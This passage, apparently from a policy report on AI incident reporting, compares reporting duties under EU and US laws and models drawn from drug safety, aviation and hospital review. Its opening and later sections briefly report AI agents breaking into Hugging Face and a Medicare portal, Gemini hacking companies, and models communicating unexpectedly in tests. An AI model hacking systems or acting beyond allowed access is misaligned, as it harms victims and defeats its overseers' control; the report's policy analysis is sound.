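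OpenAI did not file a formal report on the later RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office also knew about this incident and was in contact with the company. When a law does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report, a company can notify regulators of one break-in and not the next, and nobody can easily tell whether it has broken the rules.

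California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Three of the state's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, mostly death or injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The incident probably would not have been reportable in New York or Illinois either, had their laws been in force, because they define reportable incidents in nearly the same way.

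The incident looks like a control incident under the federal guidance, which appeared three months later, but that guidance is not legally binding. None of these AI laws required Hugging Face, the victim, to report the incident either. Other rules could have applied to it if, for example, the agents had exposed personal data.

### A missed diagnosis

For a more ordinary harm, suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to check chest scans. The tool misses a blood clot in a patient's lung, the doctor trusts it and sends her home, and she suffers lasting heart damage. The table shows who would have to report this under each law if it happened where that law applies.

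| Law | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from August 2028, if it identifies a serious incident | No, because medical device law covers the injury |
| EU medical device law | Depends on the country | Yes, normally within 15 days of learning of it |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No | Only if one of the most capable general-purpose models was involved |
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
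| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | No |
| US federal guidance on control incidents | No | No |
| US medical device rules | Yes, to the manufacturer | Yes, to the FDA |

The "yes" answers come almost entirely from medical device law, which is much older than the AI laws. To avoid duplicate reports, the EU deliberately limited providers' reports on medical devices under Article 73 of the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights. If the tool missed clots mainly in women, the developer might have to report possible discrimination under the Act, but a hospital with one injured patient would be unlikely to notice the pattern.

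The American AI laws do not apply because they were written for disasters. Even if the tool ran on a frontier model, a mistaken reading is not a loss of control, and harm to one patient is far below the threshold of 50 people. The federal guidance does not apply either, because the tool performed the task its operator gave it, although it performed it badly.

If the doctor uses a general chatbot instead of an approved device, the US device rules would usually not apply, and none of the US laws in the table would require a report. Mills notes that in the EU, a deployer who repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations, so a hospital that set up a chatbot to read scans could be responsible for the reports itself. If a patient consults a chatbot at home, as the man with bromide poisoning did, there is no deployer to report the harm. Neither SB 53 nor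 SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, would require a report.

Every "yes" in the table also depends on somebody suspecting the tool and not just the doctor.

### Are the thresholds too narrow?

Narrow reporting thresholds have advantages. They can spare agencies unusable reports, such as the million Amazon sent NCMEC by reporting everything its scanner flagged. A state office that receives three reports a year can investigate all of them properly. A high threshold can also be clearer, since companies can usually tell whether somebody has died but may argue for weeks about whether an agent's action was "significant". And lawmakers can reasonably leave crashes and medical injuries to regulators who understand cars and hospitals.

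Complying with reporting rules also costs money. 송 cites an estimate that complying with the AI Act costs €29,300 a year for each high-risk system, though this covers all the Act's requirements, not just incident reporting. The expense would be minor for a large developer but could matter to a small company that makes one hospital tool. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems in general, and that the 2026 changes mostly postponed this problem without fixing it.

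The American thresholds may produce almost no reports, even of serious incidents. According to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout so far has clearly met the bar. They describe an OpenAI agent that breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked for comment.

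GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. The Hugging Face case supports this. According to 虎嗅网, investigators found that OpenAI's staff noticed models communicating in unexpected ways during tests in May but let training continue. A duty to report near misses might have alerted a regulator two months before the break-in, if somebody at OpenAI had recognised that the behaviour was important. GovAI also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

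These proposals mainly concern failures that developers can see, or could see if they looked, so they would help much more in the Hugging Face case than in the case of the patient with the blood clot. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), which summarizes a memo from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, comes closer to addressing harm that only people other than the developer observe. It argues that reporting must cover the whole supply chain because of open-weight models.

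Matias and Zhang also object to defining the RAISE Act's scope by the computing power used to train a model. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that open-weight models could drive a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A model too small for the Act to cover can still do serious damage if someone gives it enough freedom and the right tools. Matias and Zhang would therefore consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it can operate.

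Broader coverage would be harder to enforce. A regulator can monitor a dozen frontier developers, but not everyone who downloads a model or builds an agent with it. Matias and Zhang add that no agreed standards exist for describing AI incidents, so reports from thousands of deployers might be impossible to compare. They also say that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports less burdensome to file.

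## Designing duties that do not overload those who report or receive

Lawmakers could extend AI reporting to more kinds of harm and more kinds of organisation, but every report takes time to write and to read. Police already receive more reports of child abuse images than they can investigate. Lawmakers therefore need to design duties that reveal where AI systems are doing harm without requiring everyone to report everything.

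Two proposals adapt *adverse event reporting*, which doctors and manufacturers use to report harm from medicines, to AI. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, compared 11 existing systems, of which five were wholly or mostly voluntary, three mandatory and three mixed. They recommend that AI reports be mandatory for a few severe kinds of event and voluntary for the rest. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reach much the same conclusion in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gailmard, Spence and one of their co-authors also worked on the California report.

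### Who should file

Both proposals would make reporting mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Gailmard and colleagues argue that developers know most about how their systems behave and fail. That is a good reason to make developers explain a failure, but not a good reason to rely on them to discover the harm.

Reporting could be split so that an organisation that learns of a severe outcome in its ordinary work sends a short notice, and the developer then answers the technical questions. A hospital, for example, would only have to report that staff had used an AI system and suspected that it contributed to a death. It would not have to prove that the AI caused the death.

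Even this could be hard on small deployers. A dental practice with six employees cannot analyse software logs. Bommasani and colleagues point to US workplace safety rules, which excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping some injury records. They also suggest asking for more documentation as the harm gets more serious. A small practice could skip routine returns but fill in a five-minute form after a death or serious injury. Exempting small practices entirely would be a mistake, since small deployers may together treat a large share of patients.

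Users and relatives would report voluntarily. Their accounts would often be incomplete, but an administrator could still test them for patterns, as in aggregated individual reporting.

### The fields that join two records

Drug regulators ask for surprisingly little at first. A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an adverse event, according to *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development*. An AI report could be just as short. Besides a contact for the reporter, it would need:

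- *System*: the product's name and the company that supplied it.
- *Version*: the version of the software or model, or a code that lets the developer look it up.
- *Time*: when someone used the system and when the harm occurred.
- *Outcome*: what happened, and which record shows it.

The version is the hardest detail to get, because users rarely know it. A product could display a short code with each session that a nurse could copy without understanding. In the bromism case, the doctors could have supplied the product's name, approximate dates and a diagnosis, but could only have guessed the version. The form should accept "unknown", or people will give up or invent an answer.

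None of these fields contains a conversation or a medical chart. Conversations and charts can stay where they are until someone has a good reason to compare them and either consent or a legal order. But a session code still identifies an account to the developer, so sending it with the outcome could tell a company that a particular user is in a psychiatric ward. The authority that receives the report could keep the outcome to itself and ask the developer only about the software, unless the patient agrees to share more.

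### One place to report

A hospital that suspects an AI tool of causing harm may have to work out whether the tool is a medical device, whether an attacker interfered with it and whether personal data leaked. Each answer can mean reporting to a different agency. Bommasani and colleagues warn that separate reporting systems will wear out the people who report.

Gailmard and colleagues propose a central office that would receive reports and pass them to agencies such as the FDA, NHTSA or CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. They would extend existing systems where possible. A 2022 US law offers a precedent, since it requires federal agencies that receive a cyber incident report to share it with CISA. It also set up a council to reconcile overlapping reporting duties.

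In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company could use it to meet its reporting duties under several laws, including those on data protection, network security and the digital resilience of banks. As proposed, it did not cover serious incidents under the AI Act. If an attack on a hospital's AI tool leaked records and injured a patient, someone would still have to report the injury separately.

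A shared form would also leave the laws unchanged, including their different deadlines. EU data protection law has given companies 72 hours to report a breach, while the AI Act allows up to 15 days for most serious incidents. The form could ask everyone a few common questions, then show each reporter only the further questions that apply. It should collect little else, because a central store of reports on accidents and security flaws would attract hackers.

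In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, suggests that governments begin with security incidents, arguing that officials already know how to collect security data and that companies are less likely to fight this than a register of harms for which people could sue them. The proposal is politically realistic, but it would leave out nearly all the injuries, arrests and deaths in the cases above. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of incidents and create a path towards federal reporting.

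### What is urgent and what can wait

Drug companies send reports of deaths and life-threatening reactions quickly, often within 7 to 15 days. They send routine reports in batches, every quarter for a medicine's first few years and then annually, according to *Discrepancies in regulations in post-marketing safety surveillance of drug-device combination products*. AI reporting could use a similar division and add random sampling for the most common errors:

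| Event | When to report | What to send |
|---|---|---|
| Death, serious injury, wrongful arrest or continuing danger | Within days | The basic fields, with details later |
| Lesser harm, or a near miss that could have been severe | Every quarter | The same fields, in one file |
| Minor error | Every quarter | The total, and full reports on a random 5% |

Here is an invented example of how much work sampling could save. Each year, a country's hospitals record 200 deaths and 40,000 minor errors in which staff suspect AI played a part. A report on a death takes ten hours, six to write and four to review. A report on a minor error takes one hour to write and review. With sampling, staff also spend one minute logging each minor error to create a complete list to sample from.

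| | Report everything | All deaths and 5% of minor errors |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 200 × 10 = 2,000 hours | 200 × 10 = 2,000 hours |
| Full reports on minor errors | 40,000 × 1 = 40,000 hours | 2,000 × 1 = 2,000 hours |
| Logging minor errors | Included above | 40,000 × 1 minute ≈ 670 hours |
| Total | 42,000 hours | About 4,670 hours |

Sampling cuts the work by 89%, but it loses information. If 400 of the minor errors come from the same fault, the sample will contain about 20 of them. The authority would multiply by 20 to estimate the total, and its estimate could by chance fall anywhere from about 230 to 570. That is accurate enough to show the problem is common. But if a fault causes only ten errors, there is a 60% chance the sample will miss all ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Staff should therefore be free to report any minor error that looks strange, as long as the authority keeps those reports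 out of its estimates.

The authority should also choose the sample, after the quarter ends. A hospital that chose its own 5% could leave out embarrassing cases, and one that knew the sample in advance could take more care over the errors it expected to report.

Both proposals recommend starting with a narrow set of severe events, because broad criteria can produce so many reports that the important ones are hard to find. Reviewing reports is also expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that running CISA's mandatory reporting system will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be larger. Gailmard and colleagues admit that a narrow start could direct scarce money towards speculative dangers and away from existing harms such as bias. A small random sample would still capture some everyday harms, but it could not reveal discrimination that nobody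 had logged.

### Telling the developer and counting use

The authority should forward urgent reports to the developer, since a doctor or police officer may not know which developer's model a product uses. Forwarding reports would also reduce a developer's incentive to avoid looking for harms, because once it received a report, it could no longer claim to be unaware of the event, and any duty that depends on notice would begin. The authority might have to delay forwarding a report if police were investigating the developer.

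The developer would reply with the version involved, any similar cases it knew of and what it planned to change. The person who reported the harm should hear the result, because they may still be using the product and people have little reason to keep reporting if nothing seems to happen.

Other developers may also need a warning. Bommasani and colleagues note that a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards can often defeat those of others. Security researchers already handle such flaws through *coordinated disclosure*, in which they tell the affected companies privately and give them time to fix a flaw before publishing it.

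Counts of harm also need figures on exposure, and Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of such figures as an unsolved problem. The simplest rule is for whoever can already count use to report it. Hospitals could report the number of scans a tool examined, police the number of searches, carmakers the miles driven with a system on, and chatbot companies the number of conversations with each version. For open-weight models, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the sites hosting them publish download figures. Downloads would be a poor measure of use, since one download could serve a single hobbyist or a business with a million customers.

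A range would often be enough if companies object that exact usage figures would help their competitors. For example, if a product had between 1 and 2 million uses and 30 serious injuries, its rate would be between 15 and 30 injuries per million uses, which is precise enough to distinguish it from a product with a rate of 200 per million.

### Sentinel sends questions to the data

Not all evidence has to arrive as reports. The FDA monitors medicines through Sentinel, a network that leaves patients' data with the insurers and health systems that already hold it. As FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access to the Sentinel System* explains, a study works like this:

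1. Each partner converts its records into a common format.
2. The FDA designs a study with Sentinel's operations centre, which writes a single program to carry it out.
3. Each partner runs the program on its own records, behind its own firewall.
4. The partners return results without patients' identities, and the FDA reviews the combined figures.

The Sentinel Initiative (2025) reports that its network is still adding records for 138.7 million people. The database contains 541.5 million patient identifiers, more than the US population, partly because people who change insurers can receive a new one. An illness that develops years after a treatment may therefore appear under a different identifier from the treatment.

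Sentinel had completed 784 analyses since 2016, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with the drug industry. The analyses contributed to 12 drug label changes and one withdrawal, among other decisions. Those numbers are small compared with 784, but an analysis that finds no extra risk is also useful.

This kind of system is expensive. In 2019 the FDA awarded a contract worth up to $220 million over five years to run Sentinel, according to Harvard Medical School. The ceiling later rose to $310 million over five and a half years, according to the contract database HigherGov. That averages about $56 million a year, although the FDA may have spent less, and the money also paid for new methods and data.

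Sentinel's design would suit AI tools inside hospitals. An authority could ask every hospital how many patients a scanning tool had cleared of blood clots, and how many of them came back with one within 30 days. Each hospital would send back two numbers without sharing any patient's chart.

The Sentinel model would suit chatbots badly. A Sentinel partner can study a medicine because it holds records of both the prescription and the later diagnosis. With a chatbot, the developer holds the conversations and the hospital holds the diagnoses, so somebody would have to match individuals across the two sets of records, perhaps using scrambled identifiers for people who had agreed to take part.

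Much of Sentinel's data also comes from insurance claims. Claims show which medicines patients received because pharmacies bill for them, but a hospital may not bill separately for using AI. The FDA told the industry at a later meeting that, even for medicines, gaps in claims data are one of the main reasons Sentinel cannot be used to answer some questions. It added that better links to other records could solve many of these problems.

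### How pilots report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976.

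The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, helps pay for the system. NASA runs it, because people are more willing to confess a mistake to an agency that cannot punish them. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the process:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else involved describes what happened.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They can send an alert if they see a hazard that someone needs to fix.
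3. Staff put every report into a broad category, combine reports of the same event and choose some for full analysis. They may phone the reporter for details.
4. They return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, remove other identifying details and destroy the original.
5. The selected reports go into a public database.

The reporter gets limited protection in return. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been unintentional. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence of incompetence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The pilot must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned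 of it. This protection covers only the FAA's own penalties and would not stop an injured passenger from suing, although Gailmard and colleagues list it as a shield against civil liability.

NASA says its aviation reporting system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA's *Supporting Statement* lists a cost of about $3 million a year and a forecast of about 126,000 aviation reports, or only about $24 per report. Airlines forward 85% of the reports from their own safety systems, so most reporters do not have to fill in a second form. Hospitals and AI companies could forward reports from their own systems in the same way.

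The low cost also depends on not studying every report in depth. According to an older InvestigateWest article, staff fully processed only 20% of reports.

An AI version of aviation's incident reporting scheme could collect near misses from engineers, doctors and police officers who would hesitate to tell a regulator. But the promise not to suspend a licence, which is valuable to pilots, would not help most software engineers, because they have no such licence. They are more likely to fear losing their job or being sued, so they would need a different kind of protection. Users who receive bad advice from a chatbot have usually broken no rule, so a promise not to punish them would give them no reason to report.

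The confidentiality that makes people willing to report would also make it harder to link their reports to other records. Once NASA has removed the identifying details and destroyed the original, nobody can readily match a report to a hospital chart. The reports also cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose what to send and NASA does not verify the reports, according to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*. When reports passed 100,000 in 2023, NASA took this as a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, but the count alone cannot confirm that.

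### Privileged reports in hospitals

US hospitals have stronger protection when they study their own mistakes. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created *patient safety organisations*, which collect reports from hospitals and other healthcare providers, compare them and advise members on preventing similar harm. Material that a hospital prepares for these organisations is *privileged*, meaning that people who sue the hospital generally cannot obtain it or use it in court.

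The privilege does not cover original records such as medical charts, so an injured patient can still get those. It also does not excuse a hospital from filing reports that other laws require, such as those on medical devices.

The US health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations. The government certifies them but does not fund them, so most of the cost falls on their members or parent organisations. No public figure for their combined cost exists to compare with the cost of Sentinel or ASRS.

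These organisations would suit errors that hospital staff can recognise but would rather not publicise, such as a note-writing tool leaving out allergies. One hospital might see a single case and blame the doctor who signed the note, while an organisation with fifty member hospitals could see that the same product was involved in similar cases elsewhere. In 2023 President Biden ordered the health department to work with such organisations on recording clinical errors that involve AI, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

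The protection applies only to healthcare, so a police force or school could not use it. It can also keep information from the company that needs it, because the law lets hospitals share protected material about FDA-regulated products with their manufacturers but has no similar exception for an ordinary chatbot. A patient safety organisation could still send the chatbot's developer a summary that identified nobody, but that summary might lack the details needed to find the conversation.

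### Fear of lawsuits and the case for voluntary reports

McGregor blames the law for much of the silence about AI failures, because a company's honest account of a harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. After that verdict, a company lawyer might well advise engineers to write less down.

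McGregor suggests that companies keep collecting incidents and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could get faults fixed, but it could also leave regulators and injured people with a list of software changes and no explanation of why the company made them.

Gailmard and colleagues prefer a *safe harbour*, under which regulators would not punish a company that reported promptly and openly, unless it had been wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. Companies would still fear private lawsuits. The rules on patient safety organisations offer a reasonable compromise, because they protect the analysis but not the underlying records. Under similar rules, an AI company could discuss a failure candidly in its report, and an injured user could still ask a court for the chat logs.

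A safe harbour could also encourage companies to look for harms. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies can report an event accurately only if they are equipped to notice it. Regulators could limit the protection to companies that meet a minimum standard of monitoring.

They also suggest that a developer could be exempt from some mandatory reports if it tests a product thoroughly before release and publishes a summary. This would reward testing, but it is a riskier suggestion because reports are most valuable when the tests were misleading, as with Epic's first sepsis model.

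There is a good case for keeping much of the system voluntary. A legal duty does not guarantee reports, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even where reporting vaccine reactions is mandatory. Someone who reports under threat of a fine may write as little as possible, while pilots who report voluntarily to NASA describe near misses that nobody would otherwise hear about. A voluntary scheme can also start before a legislature has defined every kind of incident. Companies might share their data in return for combined data from the rest of the industry, as insurers do when they pool claims.

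Voluntary reporting works best when everyone wants the problem fixed. It is least dependable after a death that could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, so a small core of mandatory reporting is still necessary.

### Estimating the harm nobody reported

Even a well-designed duty will miss cases. If two organisations separately record the same kind of harm, researchers can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

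In an invented example, police list 120 crashes involving a certain driver-assistance system, insurers list 150, and 60 crashes appear on both lists. The police therefore know about 60 of the insurers' 150 crashes, or 40%. If they also know about 40% of all such crashes, their 120 cases are 40% of the total:

*estimated total = 120 × 150 ÷ 60 = 300*

The two lists together contain 120 + 150 − 60 = 210 different crashes, so about 90 are missing from both. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 260 to 340.

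The calculation assumes that a crash on one list is no more likely than any other crash to be on the other. That is often false, because a severe crash tends to bring both a police officer and an insurance claim. Suppose that there were really 700 crashes, of which 100 were severe:

| | Actual crashes | Police list | Insurers' list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 60 | 90 | 54 |
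| Minor | 600 | 60 | 60 | 6 |
| Total | 700 | 120 | 150 | 60 |

The totals on the lists are the same as before, so the formula still gives 300, less than half the true number. The police and insurers each knew about only one in ten of the minor crashes, but the severe crashes make the overlap between their lists so large that they seem to have found most of the crashes.

Estimating the two groups separately solves the problem in this example, giving 60 × 90 ÷ 54 = 100 severe crashes and 60 × 60 ÷ 6 = 600 minor ones. With real data, this correction would be less exact because some minor crashes are still more noticeable than others. A separate list from hospitals could help show how strongly the lists depend on one another.

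Other errors push the estimate up. Drivers may call their insurer to avoid involving the police, which makes the overlap too small. Poor matching has the same effect. If clerks failed to recognise ten of the 60 shared crashes because of a misspelt name or a wrong date, the estimate would rise from 300 to 120 × 150 ÷ 50 = 360. Each list is also useful for this purpose only if it records that the system was on, which police reports and insurance claims often do not.
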